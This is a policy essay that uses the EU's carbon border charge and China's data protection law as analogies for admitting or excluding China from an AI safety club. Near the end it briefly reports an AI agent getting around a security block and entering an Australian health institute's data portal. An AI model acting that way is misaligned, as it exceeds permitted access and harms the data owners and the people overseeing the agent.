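Suppose, for illustration, that making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and that the EU's benchmark for free allowances is 1.4 tonnes. For 2026 the importer subtracts 97.5 percent of 1.4 from 2 and owes 0.635 certificates, or about €48. If the producer's government charges €10 per tonne on all the producer's emissions, the producer has paid €20 and the importer's bill falls to €28. But if that government gives free allowances for 90 percent of those emissions, the producer has paid only €2 and the importer still owes €46.

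| Carbon price at home | Charge per tonne of steel, 2026 | Charge in 2034, at the same certificate price |
|---|---|---|
| None | €48 | €151 |
| €10, paid on all emissions | €28 | €131 |
| €10, with 90 percent of allowances free | €46 | €149 |

The deduction gives other governments a financial reason to price carbon. Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* gives the example of Mozambique, which sent over 95 percent of its aluminium exports to the EU in 2019. Mozambique's producers will pay a similar amount whether or not their government taxes carbon, but a tax would keep the revenue in the country.

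The EU settled the detailed rules for the deduction only in November 2026. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) lists China, India, South Korea and Britain among the countries whose systems the EU recognises. To qualify, a scheme must be mandatory for producers and cover goods for the home market as well as exports, so a government can't secure the deduction by taxing only exports to Europe. Importers can deduct only what producers paid after free allowances and refunds.

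These rules are close to a carbon version of a pure safety condition. A Chinese steelmaker that buys allowances gets a deduction, while an American steelmaker in a state without a carbon price gets none, even though most EU members are American allies. Norway and Switzerland are exempt because the EU has linked its carbon market with theirs.

### What the four governments said

Ministers from the four countries, known as the BASIC group, called the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) discriminatory and unfair to developing countries in April 2021, three months before the European Commission published its proposal, according to RegFollower (2021). In November 2022 they wanted "a united solidarity response by developing countries", The Hindu reported. A year later they described carbon border taxes as a disguised restriction on trade, a phrase that echoes WTO law (Business Standard, *Unilateral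 carbon border taxes are coercive trade measures*, 2023). They repeated their opposition in Wuhan in July 2024.

They also used formal channels. China, on behalf of all four, asked for a separate agenda item on unilateral trade measures at the 2023 and 2024 UN climate summits, but didn't get one. China and India each submitted papers to the WTO in 2023 asking members to discuss environmental measures that restrict trade. At the 2025 summit in Belém (COP30), governments agreed to hold dialogues on climate and trade over the next three years, where critics can object to CBAM but have no power to change it.

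The complaint has some merit. *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (Fischer and Mehling, 2026) notes that the 44 least developed countries have about 14 percent of the world's population but produced only about 1.1 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from fuel and industry in 2019. CBAM can move money from such countries to the EU budget, even though rich countries have promised them climate finance. Fischer and Mehling would let the poorest countries meet the charge at a lower carbon price or by paying for emissions cuts at home. The argument is weaker for China, the world's largest emitter.

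### What each government did

All four countries had a carbon policy or a plan for one before European politicians began discussing CBAM in July 2019.

| Country | Before July 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| China | Plan for a carbon market in eight industries, 2016 | Market for power stations, 2021; extension to steel, cement and aluminium, 2025 |
| India | Tradable energy-saving targets for heavy industry, 2012 | Carbon credit trading scheme, 2023; first emissions targets under it, 2025 |
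| Brazil | Climate law that provided for a carbon market, 2009 | Emissions trading law, December 2024 |
| South Africa | Carbon tax, June 2019 | Higher tax rates; second phase of the tax, January 2026 |

China's 2016 plan for its carbon market already included steel, cement and aluminium, so CBAM can't have given Beijing the idea, but it may have affected the timing. The market covered only power stations for four years, and then the government added the three industries whose exporters were most likely to face the charge. But these industries are also among the country's largest emitters, so officials might have chosen them anyway.

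The free allowances suggest that China's main aim wasn't to keep carbon payments that would otherwise go to the EU. For their first year in the market, companies in the three new industries got allowances roughly equal to their emissions. Most therefore had little to pay, and a European importer would have had little to deduct from the CBAM charge. Beijing has said it will gradually introduce paid allowances. Introducing them first for steel and aluminium would be better evidence of a response to CBAM.

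India's scheme grew out of its energy-saving targets. The government limits each company's emissions per unit of output, and companies that stay below their limit earn credits they can sell to companies that exceed theirs. CBAM seems to have influenced the government's efforts to get the scheme recognised abroad. IANS's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026) reported in July that India was asking the EU and Britain to recognise both the scheme and Indian carbon auditors. Britain has since recognised the scheme for its own border charge, due in 2027, according to Open Magazine's *UK CBAM Explained* (2026).

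In the same month, Shukla and Shandilya (2026) argued in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices* that the scheme might not qualify for the EU's deduction. The November rules resolved much of this doubt by accepting systems that set a baseline and trade credits. However, an Indian steelmaker that exactly meets its target pays nothing for its emissions, so recognition alone won't reduce the EU charge on its steel.

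Of the four countries, Brazil offers the strongest evidence that CBAM sped up domestic carbon pricing. A 2009 law had led to no carbon market for fifteen years when Congress passed an emissions trading law during CBAM's trial phase, in which importers had to report emissions but not pay. Fischer and Mehling describe how border charges can lead industry to support domestic carbon pricing it once opposed, and Brazil's main industry confederation did back a regulated market. But Brazil was also preparing to host COP30 and wanted a policy to present there. The law will take at least five years to take full effect, so exporters will pay the European charge for some time before they can deduct much for carbon costs paid at home.

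South Africa's carbon tax began a month before the CBAM debate. The government has since raised the rate from 120 rand per tonne to 308 rand in 2026, citing border charges as one reason. But companies still pay no tax on at least 60 percent of their emissions, so the average is about 123 rand (roughly €6) per tonne, compared with about €75 for a CBAM certificate. Companies can lower their tax further by buying carbon offsets. The government would probably have cut the tax-free share for exporters by now if it had mainly wanted to keep CBAM revenue at home.

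### Separating CBAM from other causes

The number of carbon taxes and markets outside the EU rose from 32 in 2019 to 57 in August 2025, according to World Bank figures cited by Fischer and Mehling. Resources for the Future counted 44 policy advances in 37 countries between January 2019 and July 2024, including several that were still under discussion. The European Commission calls CBAM a "catalyst" for this trend. But governments also made new climate pledges in those years and needed revenue after the pandemic, so it is unclear from these counts how many would have acted without CBAM.

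*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy, 2026) used data on 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 to test whether those that sold more CBAM goods to the EU became more likely to adopt carbon pricing after 2019. This comparison helps isolate the CBAM's effect because a general enthusiasm for carbon pricing should affect exposed and unexposed countries alike. The paper found that each additional percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adoption by about 2 percent.

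That effect is modest for large economies that sell most of their goods elsewhere, and much bigger for a country like Mozambique. The estimate probably still includes some other influences. Turkey and Ukraine, for example, are highly exposed to CBAM but have also applied to join the EU, which gives them a separate reason to copy its laws.

Bahí and colleagues also found that the effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. China, Brazil and South Africa are upper-middle-income, but India is poorer. The average result is therefore weak evidence that CBAM led to India's scheme, though India has more administrative capacity than most countries at its income level.

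Down To Earth's *EU carbon tariff could influence climate policies beyond its borders* reports a modelled estimate from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that emissions would fall by 691 million tonnes a year if major trading partners responded with carbon prices, 73 percent more than under EU climate policy alone. The estimate shows how much that response would matter, but not whether CBAM will produce it.

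CBAM's direct cost to most countries is small, which is one reason to be cautious about crediting it with their policy changes. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *Greening at the border*, find a limited effect on trade overall, with much higher costs for some suppliers of iron, steel and aluminium. A government might reasonably help those suppliers without changing the rules for its whole economy. CBAM probably brought Brazil's law forward and may have done the same for China's expansion. In India it seems to have influenced the design of the scheme more than the decision to have one, and in South Africa there is little sign that it changed what companies pay.

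### Threats, a lawsuit and a trade deal

Hagen and Schneider assumed in their models that countries would answer a carbon club's tariffs with tariffs of their own. None of the BASIC states appears to have done so yet. India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, threatened in 2025 to retaliate if carbon border charges hurt Indian exports. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" when the charge took effect in January 2026. On December 1, the day of the deal on 417 more products, the ministry opened a consultation on whether CBAM breaks trade rules and how China should respond. Yicai Global reports that the ministry has not begun a formal investigation or taken countermeasures. The consultation runs until December 31, so China's position could change soon.

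Russia made the formal legal challenge, requesting consultations with the EU at the WTO in May 2025. Such a request is only the first step in a dispute. Russia had little to lose, since sanctions had already blocked much of its steel trade with Europe. A final ruling may never come, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019.

India has mostly bargained instead. The trade agreement it concluded with the EU in January 2026 did not exempt its steel from CBAM, but it included a promise that India will get any flexibility the EU grants another country under CBAM. The Commission had already told the United States in August 2025 that it would work on "additional flexibilities" for American companies. India's clause makes it harder for the EU to turn a carbon condition into a political one by giving its allies easier terms.

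### Did a rival carbon bloc form?

The BRICS countries tried to form a common front. In April 2025 China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, urged them to respond together to measures such as CBAM (S&P Global (2025)). On August 18, 2026, BRICS environment ministers in New Delhi called such charges "unilateral, punitive, discriminatory and protectionist", according to Outlook Business' *BRICS unanimously opposed the EU’s CBAM and similar carbon-linked trade barriers*. BRICS has no common carbon price or border charge against Europe, and its members use its carbon markets partnership mainly to share experience.

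Meanwhile, Brazil and China joined the EU, Britain, Canada, Chile, Mexico and others in launching the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets at the leaders' meeting before COP30 in November 2025. In compliance markets, the law requires companies to take part. The members want to compare how they measure emissions, account for carbon and use offsets, and perhaps make their markets compatible later. India and South Africa were not among the first signatories.

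The coalition requires very little of its members. It has neither the minimum carbon price nor the common border charge that a group of economists at Harvard and MIT proposed before the summit. Even so, China is unlikely to have helped found the coalition if it had wanted carbon rules that European officials couldn't recognise.

No rival carbon bloc has formed, by the definition of bloc consolidation used for AI. Memberships overlap, and the four countries have moved towards European-style carbon pricing, though with much lower prices. None of them would lose much by leaving BRICS's carbon partnership.

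The dispute added to the bad feeling at UN climate talks. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that many developing countries saw the treatment of CBAM as one of the flaws in the final text at the November 2026 summit. But Chatterjee and Kung, who write for an advocacy network critical of the EU, blame the pact's collapse mainly on a disagreement over fossil fuels.

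The BASIC statements were a poor guide to what the four governments did. Issuing a joint condemnation takes little effort and keeps up pressure for better terms while each government prepares for the charge at home. Governments might likewise denounce an AI safety club while drafting testing laws.

AI safety clubs may be more likely to divide richer states from poorer ones than to harden US-led and China-led blocs. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) describes the EU's carbon border charge as a one-sided version of a climate club. It warns that if other large economies copied the charge, trade could split between richer states that comply and poorer ones that lack the capacity to. An AI club that required expensive testing agencies would carry the same risk, because Ethiopia and Zambia couldn't afford to join.

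### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors can calculate a steel plant's emissions in tonnes from its fuel and materials, and officials can multiply those tonnes by a price. Even so, Chinese machinery exporters object that the EU's default values differ between countries, and Resources for the Future points out that a country can send its cleanest products to Europe and sell the dirtier ones elsewhere. AI has no agreed unit of danger, and testers may miss a weakness that the next team finds. Anyone who has an open-weight model can also strip out its safeguards after it has passed every test, whereas the emissions from making a tonne of steel are fixed by the time it reaches the border.

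The EU also has more leverage over steel exporters than a club would have over users of AI models. An Indian steelmaker that lost its European customers couldn't replace them in China, which makes more than half of the world's steel and exports its own surplus. A ministry that loses access to American models can download a Chinese one a few months behind. In the small model of a country's choice, the overlap *d* is close to zero for steel markets and large for AI models. Advanced chips are more like steel, since Huawei can't yet match Nvidia's best, so the response to the EU's carbon charge is a better guide to how countries would react to a club that withholds chips than to one that withholds models.

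CBAM lets everyone keep trading, which is its most important difference from chip licences. A steelmaker in a country with no carbon price can still sell to Europe if its customer pays €48 a tonne, and a government that introduces half the EU's carbon price gets half the relief. Chip licences usually either allow a sale or block it. A country that fails to qualify for chips may then become tied to Huawei's, whereas a country whose steel faces a charge has no need to switch to anything. The lack of a rival carbon bloc is therefore weak evidence that excluding countries from AI technology wouldn't create a rival bloc.

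An AI club could copy this feature in part, for example by charging customers more for cloud computing if their governments have no testing law. That would keep those customers on the club's technology and give their governments a reason to pass such a law. But a charge suits carbon dioxide better than AI, because each tonne does the same small damage whoever emits it. A single AI customer might use a model to design a pathogen, and charging that customer more would be a poor substitute for refusing them access.

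## Why China's data protection law resembles Europe's, and where it departs

China has copied Europe's data protection law far more closely than its carbon pricing, but has got less in return. Much of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Yet a European company that wants to send customer records to Shanghai still has to show that they will be safe there, whereas the EU will let importers deduct what a Chinese steelmaker has paid for carbon at home.

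### The two laws side by side

Both laws regulate what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, from shopping habits to medical records. The Chinese provisions below follow the English version by Creemers and Webster (2021), *Translation*.

| | GDPR | PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Reach beyond borders | Article 3: foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there | Article 3: foreign organisations that offer products or services to people in China or analyse their activities there, plus cases that other Chinese rules add |
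| Grounds for using data | Article 6: consent, contract, legal duty, vital interests, public task, legitimate interests | Article 13: consent, contract or staff management, legal duty, emergencies, news reporting, data already public, plus grounds that other Chinese rules add |
| Individual rights | Articles 15–20: to see, correct, delete and move one's data | Articles 45–47: the same, but moving data is subject to the regulator's conditions |
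| Impact assessments | Article 35: before any use likely to create a high risk | Article 55: before listed activities, including automated decisions and every transfer abroad |
| Maximum fine | Article 83: €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Article 66: 50 million yuan (about €6 million) or 5 percent of annual revenue |

The rules on foreign organisations are the clearest sign of copying. In *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, Li and Chen (2023) found no similar wording in Chinese legislation before the first draft of the PIPL in 2020, whereas the European Commission had proposed its version in 2012. Shared principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary, are weaker evidence because many date from OECD guidelines published in 1980.

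The legal grounds for using data differ more than the table shows. A European online shop can check orders for fraud without its customers' consent if its legitimate interest outweighs their interests. The PIPL has no such ground, so a Chinese shop would have to rely on a contract, a legal duty or consent.

The fines under China's law are at least as harsh as those under Europe's. A company with annual revenue of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €400 million in Europe and €500 million in China. Chinese officials can also fine the responsible managers personally and bar them from senior posts for a time.

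### Where China's law departs

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires data regulators to be independent of government. China's main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is both a government body and an office of the Communist Party. The same legal provision could therefore have quite different effects in Europe and China, depending on whether the regulator can act against the state.

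China also controls data exports much more tightly. Suppose a German carmaker wants to send data about its Chinese drivers to Stuttgart. Under Article 38, it must pass a CAC security assessment, get a certificate, or sign a standard contract written by the CAC, unless another Chinese rule provides a different route. Article 39 also requires it to tell the drivers who will receive the data and get their separate consent. If it holds data on enough people or runs critical infrastructure, Article 40 requires it to store the data in China, and it normally needs to pass the security assessment to export any. In that assessment, officials consider the risk to national security as well as to the drivers.

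A company sending data out of the EU can also use a standard contract, but it doesn't need an official's approval first. In some situations, the customer's consent is enough.

On paper, the PIPL covers the Chinese state too. Officials must stay within their legal powers and tell people when they use their data, unless giving notice would impede official work. Li and Chen think this part of the law is closer to the GDPR than it looks, because European law also makes special provision for public bodies. The GDPR also doesn't cover EU member states' national security work. The bigger difference is that China has other laws, such as the National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations to help with intelligence work, and no courts that could strike down such a law for violating rights.

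Three more articles deal with foreigners. Under Article 41, companies need official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. The GDPR restricts such handovers as well, though less severely. Article 42 lets the CAC blacklist a foreign organisation that violates Chinese citizens' data rights or harms China's national security or public interest. Companies in China may then be unable to send it any personal data. Article 43 lets China take "reciprocal measures" against any country that discriminates against it in data protection. (Creemers and Webster first translated the word as "retaliatory" and then corrected it.)

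The GDPR has nothing like Article 43, under which a foreign company with excellent data security could lose access to Chinese data because of its government's actions. The article adds a political condition to a law that otherwise mostly concerns how organisations handle data. There is no well-known case of Beijing using Article 43, but an AI safety law could easily contain a similar clause aimed at countries that refuse Chinese models.

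### Did China copy the law to keep market access?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the way EU rules spread without treaties. Foreign companies adopt the rules because they want European customers, and may then lobby for similar laws at home to avoid following two sets of rules. Governments may also copy EU data law so that data can flow freely from Europe, or because they regard it as the best available.

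The wish for free data flows with the EU explains very little in China's case. The EU allows such flows through an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data about as well as Europe does. Li and Chen found no meaningful discussion on either side of an adequacy decision for China. The timing also counts against this motive. In July 2020 the EU's top court struck down a data-transfer arrangement with the United States because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. China published its first draft three months later. Drafters who wanted an adequacy decision would have started with an independent regulator and limits on surveillance, but they left out both.

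Li and Chen also doubt that companies lobbied for the resemblance. They note that Google and Facebook had left the Chinese market and that the state tightly controlled Chinese technology companies abroad. They also argue that China sells few digital services to Europe, citing 2021 figures that show an EU deficit in information services of €563.6 million with the United States and a surplus of €2.7 million with China. But a trade balance doesn't show how much each side sold. And companies such as Alibaba already had to comply with the GDPR for their European customers, so they may well have preferred familiar rules at home. Lobbying is hard to rule out because the public has little access to China's legislative process.

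China began work on a data law before the GDPR existed. In 2005 a government office commissioned a bill from a team led by the law professor Zhou Hanhua, who borrowed partly from the EU's older data protection directive. According to NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, the legislature gave the law second-tier priority in its five-year plan for the term that began in 2008. It reached the top tier only in the term that began in 2018.

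In between, China tried other approaches. Prosecutors used criminal law against people who sold personal data, the legislature added consent rules to consumer law, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 included some data rights. According to IPS Journal's *A Chinese law made in Europe*, China at first seemed likely to follow the looser American model. A detailed but non-binding Chinese standard took effect in May 2018, the same month as the GDPR. It became the main guide for companies in China, according to DigiChina's *Personal Data, Global Effects*.

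Public anger helps explain why the government finally passed the PIPL. In 2019 a law professor in Hangzhou sued a safari park that had told season-ticket holders to register their faces, and the case became famous. Chinese shoppers also complained that apps charged loyal customers more than new ones. Article 24 of the PIPL bans companies from using automated decisions to charge customers unreasonably different prices. The GDPR has no such rule, so at least this provision came from domestic complaints.

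The government also wanted more control over its internet companies. In April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. The second draft of the PIPL, published later that month, added special duties for large platforms, such as appointing a supervisory body of mostly outsiders. The government would have had no reason to add these duties if it had mainly wanted to please Brussels. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan, partly under the new law.

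Borrowing from a ready model best explains why so much of the wording is European. The scholars who wrote the early bills knew European law from their academic work. The GDPR offered them tested definitions and a good reputation, which helped them justify a strict law to others in China. "This law is actually inspired very much by GDPR," the Chinese law professor Han Xinhua told IPS Journal. China Law Insight's *Personal Information Protection Law Draft* (2020) identified both the GDPR and China's own Cybersecurity Law as sources of the first draft.

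Li and Chen compare China to a spacecraft that uses a planet's gravity to pick up speed and then flies elsewhere. They expect the law's resemblance to Europe's to be temporary, because state security will shape how officials enforce it. This is plausible for the CAC, which has published little guidance on individual rights. But some of their evidence suggests the resemblance could last. Chinese courts have occasionally drawn on European experience to interpret the law's vaguer parts, and a court in Guangzhou and the EU's top court reached similar conclusions on whether a vehicle's registration number counts as personal data. Once judges and company lawyers are used to applying a borrowed rule, officials may find it harder to adapt to state security aims than Li and Chen expect.

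### TikTok's €530 million fine

In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) listed fifteen countries and territories with an adequacy decision, including Argentina, Israel, Japan and the United States, but not China. Alliances alone don't explain the list, because the EU's top court struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020. But the European Commission negotiated a replacement each time, and has made no such effort with China.

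Companies can still send data to a country without an adequacy decision, usually under a standard contract. They must first verify that the country's laws and practices protect the data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. TikTok relied on such contracts. It kept European users' data mainly in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could access it remotely. European law treats that access as sending the data to China.

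TikTok's own legal assessment identified Chinese laws that differed materially from European standards, including those on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence. The company argued that these laws didn't apply to remote access. The Irish regulator, which supervises TikTok for the whole EU, decided that TikTok hadn't shown this. It fined the company €485 million for transferring data to China and €45 million for not telling users clearly about the transfers. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it could not make them lawful within six months. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) notes that the decision was the first to enforce the EU's transfer rules concerning China.

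The PIPL's resemblance to the GDPR did little to help TikTok, because the regulator was worried about other Chinese laws. TikTok also damaged its credibility when it disclosed in April 2025 that a limited amount of European data had been stored on servers in China, after telling the inquiry that it stored none there.

The Irish courts have since allowed the data transfers to continue. In November 2025 the High Court paused the suspension, on conditions that included telling users about the regulator's decision, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The judge thought the risk to users was limited and temporary, while TikTok's losses would be almost impossible to calculate. The Supreme Court kept the pause in place in April 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

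In June the High Court agreed that TikTok had broken the law. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the regulator didn't need to study Chinese law independently, because it only had to find a gap in TikTok's assessment. But the court cancelled the orders about future transfers. The regulator had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law, and had not explained why the company's new privacy measures did not change the remedy.

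The court also upheld the regulator's power to fine TikTok but left the amount for later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. On June 30, the court delivered a separate judgment on the fines. Stanciuc (2026) reported that day in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that the €530 million fine still stood and that TikTok could keep sending data to China while the regulator reconsidered. No new order appears to have followed.

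European and Chinese data systems are therefore only partly closed to each other. Data moves between them every day, but each company has to justify its own transfers, and a regulator may reject the justification years later.

### China eases its export rules

China's controls on outgoing data had meanwhile become a problem for foreign investors. In June 2023 the head of Volkswagen's Chinese business asked Premier Li Qiang for clearer rules. At the time, a company needed a CAC security assessment to export any personal data if it held data on more than a million people or had sent abroad data on 100,000 people since the start of the previous year.

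In March 2024 the CAC relaxed these thresholds. Companies that don't run critical infrastructure can now export ordinary data on up to 100,000 people a year without any of the three procedures in Article 38. They need a security assessment only if they export ordinary data on a million people or more, or sensitive data, such as medical records, on at least 10,000. For most exports below those levels, a standard contract or a certificate is enough. The CAC also exempted much of the data companies need for hotel bookings, cross-border shopping and managing staff.

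In August 2024 the EU and China set up a channel for talks on data exports, mainly to help European companies in China export non-personal data. More detailed Chinese rules on certification took effect in January 2026. These changes make exports easier, but Li and Chen point out that the state still runs the procedures. The CAC could also lower the thresholds again without the legislature amending the PIPL.

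### Similar rules and open systems

China's data protection law and its openness to cross-border data flows have changed separately. In 2021 China adopted the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which brought its rules much closer to Europe's, but the following year it introduced strict security assessments for data exports. In 2024 it eased data exports somewhat without amending the PIPL.

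The same could happen with AI. If China adopted a testing law for frontier models with the same wording as an American-led club's, the club might still refuse to sell it chips, and each side might reject the other's test results. In the small model of a country's choice, China would then bear the safety cost *c* without getting *a*, the value of access to the club's technology. Its law would be poor evidence that the club's offer had worked, because China might have copied the text for its own reasons, as it did with privacy.

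Europeans would still benefit more if China copied their AI rules than they did when it copied their privacy rules. A Chinese citizen's right to delete data mostly benefits people in China, but a Chinese law requiring AI testing would also protect Europeans if officials enforced it, even if the two sides traded no chips and didn't accept each other's certificates.

By 2023, 162 countries had data privacy laws, according to a count Li and Chen cite, and many of those laws borrow from Europe. Guarini Global's *China's Influence in Global Data Governance Explained* describes a "Beijing Effect", in which China influences how other countries govern data partly by building their digital infrastructure. A swing state can therefore have a European-style privacy law and store its citizens' data on Chinese equipment.

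### Why AI safety could be easier or harder

Beijing has less reason to resist AI safety rules than strong privacy rights, which would limit what the state can do to its own citizens. China left those limits out of its data protection law. A rule against releasing models that help people build pathogens would mainly restrain developers, and Beijing has its own reasons to want one. Requiring approval before a model is released would also suit a government that already reviews data exports in advance.

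Bradford's theory may work better for AI than for data protection in one respect. She argues that EU rules spread most easily when a company can't cheaply make separate versions of a product for each market. TikTok can store Europeans' data separately, but training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, so a developer that wanted European customers might train one model to the stricter standard. But safeguards added after training are easier to vary, and a developer could switch them on only for Europe.

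AI safety has no equivalent of the GDPR for China to copy. Privacy law had decades of shared principles behind it, and China still took sixteen years to get from the first commissioned bill to the PIPL. AI testing is much newer, and new models may make its methods obsolete within months.

The two sides may also mean different things by safety. When the CAC assesses a data export, "security" includes the security of the state. Chinese officials could similarly apply an AI safety rule mostly to political content, so a club that accepted Chinese certificates would need to know which dangers the testers had looked for. Military rivalry is a further obstacle, because a limit on frontier models could reduce China's power relative to the United States, a risk that data protection rights such as correcting a customer record did not carry.

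Recognition would be very difficult if a club copied Europe's data test. TikTok had to show that Chinese law and practice would protect Europeans' data from the Chinese state. A Chinese AI developer might have to show that the Chinese government wouldn't use its models for cyberattacks, which no company could credibly promise.

Narrower tests would need less trust. Outsiders can't see what happens to personal data inside a Chinese company, but anyone with enough chips can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, as US government testers did with GLM-5.2. Western and Chinese testers could agree on one test, such as whether a model helps people make pathogens, and each could run it on the other side's open models without visiting the developer's lab. For closed models, they would need the developer's cooperation.

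## Admitting China to a safety club or building one without it

Britain included China in only part of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On November 1, China's vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, attended, and China endorsed a declaration on AI's risks with 27 other countries and the EU. On November 2, a smaller group of like-minded governments, without China, agreed with leading developers to test models before release. The former prime minister Liz Truss had wanted Britain to withdraw China's invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, thought a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

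Governments have since tested models together mostly without China. It didn't sign the ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and it doesn't belong to the international network of AI safety institutes that started that November. The founders of an AI safety club would have to decide whether to continue without China.

### Reasons to leave China out

Amodei would start his coalition with aligned democracies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for Washington on AI talks with China, is willing to negotiate but not to share the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

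One argument for excluding China is that nobody could check whether it kept the rules. Chatham House found that Beijing doesn't want outsiders examining its developers' weights and training. If China joined and cheated, members that kept the rules would slow themselves down for nothing. This is a good reason not to rely on Chinese promises, but a weaker reason to exclude China, because it would then make no promises and outsiders still couldn't inspect its developers' work.

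Cooperation could also help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) supports some joint work but sets out the risks. Research meant to make models safer can also make them more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a safety technique that also made chatbots more useful. A joint test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon could reveal what each government knows about such weapons. And if two countries write software together, one of them could hide a backdoor in it.

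Another argument against admitting China is that the club would lose leverage, since members normally get the benefits and China would want chips. This depends on how much China wants them. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that few orders had come in because Chinese companies were building their own hardware. He thinks that hardware is many years behind. If he is right, China would still want newer American chips, which are the ones Washington least wants to sell it.

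Finally, like-minded governments should agree faster. At Bletchley, governments that had prepared the testing agreement beforehand concluded it in a single afternoon meeting. But they are less like-minded about safety now. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A club that excluded China to save time might still be delayed by the United States.

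### What a club without China would leave uncovered

The main argument for including China is that it is the only country besides the United States with developers close to the frontier. Suppose a club without China stops an American company from releasing a model that can break into power grids. If Chinese open-weight models remain about half a year behind in hacking skills, a Chinese company could soon publish a similar model, and the club would have no say in it.

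Chinese sources object more broadly to technology restrictions. The China-based World Internet Conference published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The paper argues that export controls haven't stopped AI from spreading and have made countries less able and less willing to work together on safety. A commentary by the state-run China Economic Net also warns that technological barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone, and proposes that the US and China assess risks together.

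The claim that chip controls make China unwilling to cooperate on safety looks too strong. Washington tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still met Trump and asked for cooperation on safety. So far, China has been willing to talk about safety despite the controls.

The World Internet Conference report calls for a system centred on the UN, in which China would help write the rules, and doesn't ask for a seat in an American-led club. An invitation to accept rules that others had already written might therefore fail even if every founding member supported it.

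The timing of China's WAICO proposal is weak evidence that exclusion would lead China to build a rival. China proposed WAICO eight months after the network of safety institutes started without it, but it had been calling for a new international body since 2023 and also wanted influence in developing countries.

There is better evidence that including China had an effect. For *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews to trace how Chinese scientists got their government to take catastrophic risks more seriously. They found that the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though economic growth still took priority. The scientists had been worried since the late 2010s, so Bletchley strengthened a group that already existed.

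Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former US officials favour talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

### What the talks announced in May 2026 have produced

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides agreed to resume talks on AI. Bessent said during the visit that they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

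US and Chinese teams discussed AI in September alongside trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is the usual diplomatic wording. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

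It isn't clear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in early October that he understood it was already running. On November 10, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

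A channel between governments also depends on what companies notice and report. CCTV describes how, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around a security block and entered the data portal of an Australian government health institute. OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australia on September 10. If the portal had been Chinese, a hotline in Washington would have been useless all summer, because nobody there would have known about the breach.

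Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

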